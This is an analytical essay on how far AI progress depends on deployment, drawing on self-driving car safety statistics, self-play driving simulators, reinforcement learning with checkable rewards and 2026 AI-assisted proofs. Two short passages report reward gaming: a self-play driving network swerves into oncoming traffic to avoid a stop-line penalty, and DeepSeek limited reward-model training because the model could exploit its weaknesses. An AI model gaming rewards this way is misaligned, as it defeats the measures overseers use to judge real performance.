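A system that fails with probability *p* gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives almost exactly 3/*p* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, you need about 30,000 trials with no failure.

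| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failure | Time at 100 trials a day | Time at a million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 82 years | 3 days |

Collecting the same evidence takes most of a year or less than an hour, depending on how much use people permit. A popular chatbot can run a million trials within hours, which a surgical robot can't do. The speed limit for AI that learns from use therefore varies by system. It depends on how much use people permit and, for the learning itself, on data efficiency, meaning how few examples a system needs.

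The requirement is harder to meet than it looks. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has only a 5% chance of passing, and even one that fails once in 100,000 passes only about three times in four. A single failure raises the number of trials required to about 47,000. The trials also have to resemble later use. A million conversations from one day in March don't include the Christmas rush and can't reveal a harm that takes six months to develop.

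Data efficiency doesn't help with this part of the problem, because a model that learns from very little data must still be observed for just as long if evaluators only count its mistakes. Methods like the one from Angell and colleagues do better than counting by using the model's own probabilities. These methods work for a model's answers to known questions, but they can't be used to predict how a patient or a piece of machinery will respond to those answers.

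### Whether better learners would need less use

Alexander's main objection concerns learning, and the arithmetic supports it. In the AI Futures Project reply, he treats data efficiency as a parameter in a forecasting model. He expects it to improve as AI systems gain computing power and better algorithms and begin to help develop themselves. He sees no reason why any ultimate limit should be at the human level, especially since people differ by orders of magnitude. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Some people become very good at social science mostly by reading history and talking to others, and Alexander doesn't see why a sufficiently efficient AI couldn't do the same.

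He also asks how efficient ChatGPT would have to become before it could learn something useful about society from a few hundred million conversations a day. Those conversations exist only because so many people adopted ChatGPT, so he is conceding that use is valuable and adding that some kinds of use are already plentiful.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this. They warn that efficient learning may look like one step and turn out to be many, because there may be no single algorithm that learns efficiently in every context. Language models can already pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. The caution is reasonable, but they claim only that such an algorithm may not exist, and a forecast of decades needs something closer to the claim that it doesn't. Alexander gives no estimate of how fast data efficiency will improve.

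Reed's more radical reply is that even the most efficient learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. Simulation can't always supply that data, because some facts don't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows which product millions of buyers will prefer until they have bought it, so even a much better program couldn't find the answer in existing data.

Reed himself calls the claim about missing data partly a guess. He concludes that AI must spread throughout the economy before it becomes superintelligent in most fields, but his argument shows only that it needs some contact with each kind of task. An AI that learned as quickly as a good new employee might need a few weeks at one company, while today's models would need thousands of examples from hundreds of companies. Whether AI can learn on the job like that is a separate question, but if it can, a small amount of deployment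 would teach it a lot.

### Experiments that take years

Some information takes a long time to collect, no matter who or what is learning from it. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan says that the hard part of developing a medical treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10–15 years. Researchers have to recruit patients, treat them, and wait for the results, so measuring five-year survival takes at least five years. Under the rule of three, they also need about 3,000 patients without a case of a side effect to show that it affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

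A smarter drug designer could waste fewer trials by choosing better drugs to test, and could learn a lot from the records of old trials. But those records are least useful for the treatments that are most unlike earlier ones, and simulating the body accurately enough to replace a trial would require the knowledge that researchers run trials to get. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits for economic policy, where experiments also cause social harm.

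Experiments on objects are often much faster. Reed doubts that an AI could design a superior military drone without advice from the front line and without seeing its first prototypes crash, but engineers can test a prototype the day they finish it. A well-funded laboratory could run many such tests at once.

The time clinical trials take is therefore good evidence that AI won't cure most diseases within months of becoming very intelligent. It is weaker evidence that AI can't become as capable as the best medical researchers, who have to wait for the same trials. The delay also has little to do with slow adoption of AI. Patients enrol to receive a drug, whether a person or an AI designed it, and a company could pay for the whole trial before any hospital had bought its software.

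## Self-driving cars as a test case

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use driving as their main example of a skill that machines had to learn through use. AlphaZero needed only a few hours of self-play, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. They attribute the difference to safety, which limited each round of the feedback loop.

### From the desert to 13 cities

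In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered about seven miles of a roughly 140-mile course. Five vehicles finished the next race a year later, and in 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock city, where the vehicles had to merge and give way. Google began testing on public roads in 2009 with trained drivers ready to take over. Its project became the company Waymo, which opened a paid driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020.

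Each new setting contained something that the last one had lacked. The desert course had no traffic, and the mock city had traffic but no pedestrians. Running a fleet then caused problems that a single car could not have had. In Second Thoughts, Steve Newman describes a car park where idle Waymo cars gathered at night and honked at one another incessantly. Waymo had taught the cars to honk when another vehicle reversed towards them, which is sensible in traffic but a nuisance where many Waymo cars park together. Deployment revealed the fault, but a simulation with enough copies of the car in one place might have revealed it too.

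Waymo now enters a new city in stages. It first drives with a specialist aboard, then carries only employees, and then admits the public, sometimes from a waiting list. In Dallas, Waymo carried nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list between February and August 2026 before it opened the service to everyone. Driverless testing on the city's freeways had not yet started. The last stages can go quickly. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was about to start driverless rides for employees in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early July, and that all three cities had a commercial service by 1 September, which brought the total to 13 metropolitan areas.

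Waymo's driverless service grew very slowly for years and then fast. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without a human driver, nearly two decades after the first desert race. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, so it had doubled about every five months on average. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates from state data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026. That was 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above the previous peak in April.

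### How many miles would prove that the cars are safe

Developers also have to show that their cars are safe, and deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are rare. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 divided by the death rate, or about 275 million miles.

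Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, which would cover about 22 million miles a year. Google's real fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo now has a far larger fleet and has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week.

| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars | Time at 4 million miles a week |
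|---|---|---|---|
| Reported injuries are no more frequent than with human drivers (assuming none occur) | 3.9 million | 2 months | 1 week |
| Deaths are no more frequent than with human drivers (assuming none occur) | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |
| The death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They were right when safety is measured by deaths. Waymo's total must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but the company accumulated those miles by carrying passengers for years.

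Reaching that total doesn't settle the question either. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and a person died. The death counts even though the Waymo car wasn't to blame, because the American death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless. Including it raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a service that has driven mainly on city streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

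The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Across five metropolitan areas, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about three instead of the 58 expected at the human rate. Three is a small number, so the true average could plausibly be as high as nearly nine, but that would still be about 85% fewer than expected for human drivers. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

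Waymo produced these comparisons itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the data so that others can check the results. The human figures cover all drivers on those streets, including drunk and distracted ones, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven much less. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

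The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test, but Waymo keeps changing its software, and its main results combine every version. If a developer learns from each failure and updates the cars, some of the evidence comes from software that is no longer in use. Most updates presumably make the cars safer, so the old miles are still some evidence of safety, but they can't rule out a new fault in the latest update.

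### Billions of kilometres without a road

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if developers can't simulate driving well enough. The strongest evidence that they can is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), in which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained an AI driver without any recordings of people driving.

The researchers built a simulator called Gigaflow with eight small road maps, which they stretched, bent and flipped to create variety. Each world held up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by one neural network. The network received points for reaching destinations and staying in lane, and lost points for collisions, running red lights and jerky driving. The researchers weighted these incentives differently for each road user, so some were careful, others ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. The network had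 no input showing which kind of driver was approaching, so it had to learn to cope with all of them.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate that training cost less than $5 per million km, which puts the full run at under $8,000. They then tested the network on three standard driving benchmarks without any further training, and it beat the best specialised system on each. One benchmark, Waymax, starts from scenes that Waymo's cars recorded on real streets. The network had 187 collisions in 44,097 of these scenes, and the researchers judged that only five were both caused by the network and avoidable. Most of the others happened because another simulated car made a crash unavoidable, for example by swerving into the network's car, or because the scene began with a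 collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian.

In a longer test, the network drove more than 3 million km between incidents. That isn't fairly comparable with the American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, because every other road user in the test was a copy of the same network set to favour safety, while real streets have drivers with other habits.

The whole study took place in simulation. The simulator gave the network the positions and speeds of nearby road users, with some noise, while a real car has to work these out from cameras and other sensors, even in rain and glare. According to *TerraZero* (2026), which presents a rival simulator, Gigaflow also left out construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. Unusual situations like these are a large part of why it is hard to trust a car without a driver.

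In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used self-play to train two networks on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in a real car. On the main CARLA benchmark, which involves longer routes, their networks scored about 30 out of 100, while Apple's scored 93. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane, so one network sometimes swung into the oncoming lane to drive around it. In a set of test scenes with a pedestrian already on a crossing, the same network drove across in front of the pedestrian 15% of the time.

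This is weak evidence against self-play itself, because the Tartu networks were a tenth of the size of Apple's and had far less practice. It shows how much the results depend on the rules people write into a simulator. The red-light trick was easy to spot, and a penalty for driving through the junction would probably stop it. But Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to define giving way properly, so they suggest learning it from human drivers.

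Self-driving networks may not need much human driving data. Networks that practise only against copies of themselves can develop habits that work among the copies but confuse people, which *SPACeR* (2025) describes as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then penalised the self-play network for straying too far from it. In tests against recorded traffic, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% of scenes to 0.7%. A network that mainly imitated people, using 52 days of recordings, had a rate of 1.6%.

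The half-hour figure slightly understates how much human data the method used, because the practice scenes also took their roads, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings. The recorded drivers also couldn't react to the network, as drivers on a real street would. But the experiment suggests that a network can learn human conventions from little human data once it has had plenty of simulated practice, and that developers could collect that data from cars driven by ordinary people.

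Developers could narrow the gap in perception with learned world simulators, which are trained on recorded driving and generate what a car's sensors would have detected if it had driven differently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues propose combining such simulators with self-play, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) cites several existing ones, including GAIA-2, ReSim and DriveArena. Producing images takes much more computing than moving boxes around a map, so more realism means less practice for the same amount of computing. A learned simulator may also be least accurate in situations that rarely appear in its recordings, which is where developers need it most.

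In 2025, Waymo researchers trained models on 500,000 hours of recorded driving. The models' predictions of how traffic would move improved steadily with more computing power, following the same kind of curve as language models, and the models also drove better in simulation. Making the best use of extra computing power required increasing model size faster than the amount of data. At 25 miles an hour, 500,000 hours is about 12.5 million miles, which Waymo's fleet now covers in roughly three weeks. Waymo is therefore probably no longer short of ordinary driving data, though it is still short of data on rare events.

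Companies are already combining simulation with learning on the road. PlusAI (2026), which develops software for driverless lorries, says it rehearses difficult encounters through self-play, also draws on data from real driving, and has a separate safety system check each plan before the lorry acts on it. This combination seems a more plausible future than relying on either method alone.

### What a teenager already knows

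Alexander points out in the AI Futures Project reply that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. Apple's network had about four million times as much practice, and it mastered many of the harder manoeuvres only after 90 million km or more. So driving isn't inherently slow to learn, and Alexander thinks AI takes longer because it learns less from each example.

A teenager who learns to drive in twenty hours has already spent 16 years learning about the world. They can recognise a bicycle half hidden behind a van, they know that a child may follow a ball into the road, and they have spent hundreds of hours as a passenger. They need the twenty hours only to add driving to what they already know, so it is unfair to compare that time with the training of a network that started from nothing.

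This reply weakens Alexander's comparison but doesn't help Narayanan and Kapoor much. The teenager's 16 years included almost no driving, so most of what they needed came from other experience that was safe and easy to get. If a model can get similar knowledge from video and simulation, it may also need only a little practice on the road. It is uncertain whether current models can do this, but large improvements in data efficiency are clearly possible. *CaRL* (2025) describes a network that scored 93.1 on the nuPlan benchmark after a thousandth as much simulated experience as Apple's network, which scored 93.8. However, nuPlan was only one of Apple's three benchmarks, and its scenes last only seconds.

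Teenagers also face a lower standard of proof than self-driving cars. An examiner watches them drive for perhaps half an hour and gives them a licence without requiring 275 million miles without a death, although new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones. The examiner can rely on a century of experience with human drivers, who tend to fail in familiar ways, and one bad teenage driver endangers only the people near one car. A new kind of machine has no comparable history, and every copy may have the same fault, so regulators have reason to watch it for longer.

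### Missing skill, missing proof and missing permission

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the two decades to safety, but three things can keep a driverless car off the road. The car may drive too badly, it may drive well but no one can show that it does, or an authority may refuse to allow it. Only the first is a lack of capability, although the other two can prolong that lack by denying developers data.

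Most of the early delay came from the cars' inability to drive well enough. The vehicles in the 2004 desert race had permission to drive and no ordinary traffic to deal with, but they still couldn't finish. Neural networks became good at recognising objects in images only around 2012, and the transformer dates from 2017. Much of the time that Narayanan and Kapoor count therefore passed before other areas of AI had produced the necessary inventions, and more robotaxi customers would hardly have made those arrive sooner. AlphaZero's few hours are counted from after researchers had invented its methods. A fair comparison would start counting at the same stage for both, which would still show driving to be much slower, but by a smaller margin.

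Self-driving cars still lack some skills. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California stopped for help from a remote worker 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles. Hubbard notes that the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and a request for help isn't a crash, but the cars evidently still meet many situations they can't handle alone. Newman wrote in 2025 that they couldn't yet serve freeways or snow. Waymo took them off freeways for more than two months in the summer of 2026, and they will now be tested in snow in Denver.

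The delay in the RAND calculation comes from a lack of proof that the car is safe, so it would hold back even a perfect car. Developers can shorten it by measuring injuries instead of deaths, or by reconstructing past crashes in simulation to see what their software would have done. Waymo does both. But a simulation will persuade people only as far as they trust the simulator, which they have to check against real driving.

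Regulation was not the only limit on Waymo's growth in California. In August 2026 the state's regulator allowed the company to expand from five counties to 18, but Waymo said it would do so gradually. That quarter, its cars drove 48% of their miles in the state without a passenger, up from 41% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though the cars may also have been preparing for new territory.

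Tesla's experience suggests that even heavy use doesn't guarantee that software will learn to drive safely without supervision, or that there will be enough evidence to show it can. By the time Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, its customers had driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software, many times Waymo's driverless total. Tesla still put an employee in the passenger seat of each car to watch for trouble. Because customers had supervised the software, those miles were evidence of how it performed together with a person. Mileage also wasn't the only difference between the two companies, since Tesla relied mainly on cameras while Waymo added laser and radar sensors.

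Waymo needed experience on real roads, but surprisingly little of it. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven less than a ten-thousandth of that in total without a human driver, nearly all of it in five metropolitan areas, and they already injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Almost every other city could have refused driverless cars and Waymo would still have all of this evidence. Driving therefore supports the claim that some capabilities need deployment, but it is poor evidence that they need wide diffusion.

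### How much of this applies to office work

Office work should usually allow faster learning than driving, mainly because most mistakes do less harm. A person can read an AI's draft before sending it, and their corrections show the developer what was wrong. Google's trained drivers did the same in its test cars, but they had to react within seconds, and each could watch only one car. Office AI also needs less testing to show that it is reliable enough. A company might reasonably accept an assistant that misfiles one document in 100, and checking that error rate takes only a few hundred documents.

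Office software is also much easier to copy than a self-driving car. Waymo has to buy, equip, charge and clean thousands more cars to double its driving, while a software company with enough computing power can give a new assistant to every customer overnight. The company can then collect examples of failures faster, though a new fault can spread just as quickly. Some office work is closer to driving, because a mistaken bank transfer or a missed legal deadline can be very hard to undo. Progress in that work is likely to be slower than in drafting and research.

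In other ways driving is the easier case. Everyone can agree that a collision is a failure, so Apple's researchers could express most of what they wanted in a few rewards and penalties. A bad business plan may look fine for a year, and people may never agree on why it failed. Roads are also much more alike than companies are. Waymo can use most of what it learned in Phoenix when it moves to Tampa, but an AI assistant trained on how one firm handles its accounts may have to learn the next firm's habits almost from scratch. Nobody has a simulator that models a company as well as Gigaflow models traffic.

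The two decades that driving took are therefore a poor guide to how long office work will take. The delay could be far shorter where mistakes do little harm and people notice them quickly. Where success is a matter of judgement, an AI may need real-world use for a different reason from the one that slowed the cars. Its developer can tolerate many failures but can't easily recognise them.

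## Learning from tasks that a computer can check

In mathematics and much of programming, a wrong answer to a practice problem harms nobody, and a program can mark it almost at once. Laboratories use this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the model's attempts. This is the forecasters' clearest case of capability growing without deployment, because it requires no customers, only a model, a set of problems and a marking program.

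### How the training works

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its engineers started with a pre-trained language model and repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem. It picks each word partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program scores the answers. It compares the final result with the known solution or, for a coding problem, runs the code on test cases.
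3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the group.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more probable and below-average answers less probable.

Step 3 gives each answer a number, its group-relative advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, *G* is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary.

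Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. The algorithm therefore pushes the model towards each correct answer three times as hard as it pushes it away from each wrong one. The balance depends on how many attempts succeed:

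| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success has a large effect on what the model learns, and so does a rare failure. But when every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens on the problems where the model most needs new ideas. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a group of 16 attempts will contain a correct answer less than 2% of the time.

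The score also applies to the whole answer, including any wrong turns on the way to a correct result. One answer therefore gives little information about which steps helped, but useful steps should appear more often in correct answers over many attempts. DeepSeek's run had 10,400 rounds with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the engineers took the most common of several answers. This training included no worked examples of good reasoning, yet the model's answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

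### What more computing power buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to study how results improve with computing power. Scores followed an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*(*C*) is the model's success rate after an amount of computing *C*, *R*₀ is its starting rate, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid is the amount of computing that produces half the possible gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, ten times *C*_mid produces about 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase raises that only to 99%.

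The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. A laboratory can therefore use its own records to plan much of its progress on a set of problems. The prediction is less impressive because the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar forecasts held up well in mathematics when the researchers nearly doubled the amount of computing, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

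The curve flattens, but its ceiling depends on the model and training method. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Larger models also had higher ceilings, and neither change required anything from users.

The method also needed little computing at first. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's experimental model, R1-Zero, at 3.75% of the computing used for pre-training. They report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Starting from DeepSeek's share, two tenfold increases would make this stage use almost four times as much computing as pre-training. Developers can't keep making easy gains for long by giving reinforcement learning a larger share of the budget, so later growth depends on better methods or bigger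 budgets.

### Models that set their own problems

More computing helps less if a laboratory runs out of suitable problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this shortage by having one model both set the problems and solve them. Each problem involves a short computer program, an input and its output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the program in Python supplies or checks the answer, so no person has to know it.

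To discourage useless problems, the researchers rewarded the model only for setting problems that it solved in some attempts but not all. The reward is 1 minus the success rate, so the model gets 0.875 for a problem it solves in one of eight attempts and 0.125 for one it solves in seven of eight. The researchers started the process with a single trivial program that returns its input.

They then tested the models on ordinary coding and mathematics benchmarks, which people had written:

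| Starting model | Coding average, before and after | Mathematics average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. The larger Qwen models also gained more than the smallest one. This offers some hope that a capable model can keep producing its own training tasks.

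The Llama model improved by 3.2 points overall with self-made problems, while an earlier version with human-selected problems had improved by 4.5. So self-made problems aren't always better, and the benefit depends heavily on what the starting model already knows. Python can confirm that a program produces a particular output, but not that anyone would want the program.

*ReSyn* (2026) extends the idea from single puzzles to whole families of reasoning tasks. It automatically generates practice environments, each with its own checking program. If this approach works broadly, a laboratory could use computing power in place of some of the people who write problems, at least for tasks whose rules can be programmed.

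### Whether the training adds ability

A model that scores higher after training may have learned something new, or it may just more often give answers that it could already find occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

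The trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models solved as many, and then more. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made known solutions more likely but had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

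Both results can occur together. Suppose a model solves problem X 30% of the time and problem Y 1% of the time. After training, it solves X 80% of the time and never solves Y. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 40%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve X and would have about a 92% chance of solving Y, while the trained model could solve only X.

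Guessing the final answers doesn't explain much of the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read an original model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved from a school-level benchmark, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's worked solutions, could add reasoning that the original model lacked.

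Cheng and colleagues describe a reply, the 2025 *ProRL* study, which found that longer training broadened the range of problems a model could solve. Their own 2026 experiments suggest that both sides had observed real effects. In mathematics, training usually raised the score on one attempt and lowered the score on 1,024 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised both scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% on 1,024 attempts. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training mix reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark.

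Cheng and colleagues also compared how the original and trained models solved the same 240 questions. The trained model used fewer different approaches per question, but 12.7% of its answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't prove that the trained model gained a new ability, because an approach that the original model takes 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that making rare strategies more common can even increase the number of problems a model can solve.

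A few worked solutions from a stronger model seem to remove much of the limit. Cai and colleagues identified problems that a model couldn't solve, or could barely solve, in 256 attempts. In each round, they trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems, then used reinforcement learning to make the new approaches more reliable. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had slightly reduced it. The experiment used small models and competition mathematics. A laboratory with the world's best model has no stronger model to copy, but it could pay mathematicians to write 60 solutions.

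The distinction between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an existing one also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof about 36% of the time. The model can now do something that was practically impossible before, even though it may not have learned any new kind of step. Yue and colleagues tested much shorter problems, so their results can't rule out this kind of growth.

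### The proofs of November 2026

In November 2026, AI systems produced proofs far harder than those in school competitions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge is a number theorist at Anthropic who found the proof by working with Claude, the company's AI model.

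The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. The Lean community blog certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) also ran a second, independently written checker, which accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results that the main theorems rely on. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

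Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart. This is Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that no efficient series of additions and multiplications can calculate certain algebraic expressions. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude discovered Anthropic's proof and wrote the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation.

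Outside users had no direct part in either discovery. Alpöge works at Anthropic, and the Claude model that proved VP ≠ VNP was internal. Customers may have helped indirectly, through the money they paid or through conversations used in earlier training. But neither discovery required any hospital, bank or university department to adopt AI first.

People outside the companies still contributed a lot. The Riemann proof builds on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean that volunteers and researchers maintain. Mathlib already included the exact statement of the hypothesis, which experts had checked. Alpöge also brought years of mathematical training to the work. The VP ≠ VNP proof is therefore clearer evidence of what an AI system can discover with little human direction.

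These results weaken the idea that this kind of AI can only rearrange familiar solutions. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur said the VP ≠ VNP result went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, according to 张's (2026) article *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. However, we can't tell from a proof which part of a model's training made it possible. Pre-training on more mathematics, reinforcement learning and longer searches could all have contributed.

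They also cast doubt on a view Narayanan had expressed four months earlier in the AI as Normal Technology keynote. He described creativity as "the epitome of an unverifiable task" and thought that language models were nowhere near the great moments of human insight, though there might be exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Nobody has a good test of creativity itself, but a laboratory doesn't need one if it can check what creativity produces. For example, a program can check that a proof works even if it can't measure how original the proof is, and a model may have to become inventive to solve enough hard problems.

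A broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, also rose in 2026. The research group Epoch AI builds the index by combining results from many benchmarks into a single scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The rise is good evidence that model capability has grown. It is weaker evidence about application capability, because most benchmarks have answers that are easy to mark. It also doesn't show how much of the growth came from reinforcement learning and how much from better pre-training.

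### What laboratories still need from outside

Despite its title, *Absolute Zero* started with pre-trained models. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes, and pre-training makes them possible. An untrained network would produce gibberish, so every attempt would fail and all the advantages would be zero. Pre-training requires a written record of human knowledge, but much of that record existed before anyone adopted AI.

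This kind of training also needs problems with known answers, but once people have assembled them, laboratories can reuse them to train any number of models. Khatri and colleagues ran their mathematics experiments on about 53,000 problems, and extended training by repeating the same problems.

DeepSeek needed more data to turn its experimental model, R1-Zero, into a product. R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The company collected thousands of examples of more readable reasoning. To make the model more helpful, it also built a scoring model from 66,000 pairs of answers. The questions came from public collections and from users who had agreed to share their data, and another AI model judged which answer in each pair was better.

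This is a real but modest example of deployment feedback, and it concerned work that no program could mark. The feedback was also less reliable than checking against a correct answer. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used these judgements for only the final 400 of 1,700 rounds, because with more rounds the model could learn to exploit the scoring model's weaknesses. How far skill from checkable tasks carries over to work that no program can mark is a separate question.

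AI labs can also buy training environments. An environment might be a copy of an online shop with a bug in it, and tests that check whether the model has fixed the bug. At the pace Reed described for Mechanize, about one engineer-week per environment, 1,000 engineers could make about 50,000 environments in a year. That might cover a lot of programming, but far less of the economy if every firm's work needed its own environments.

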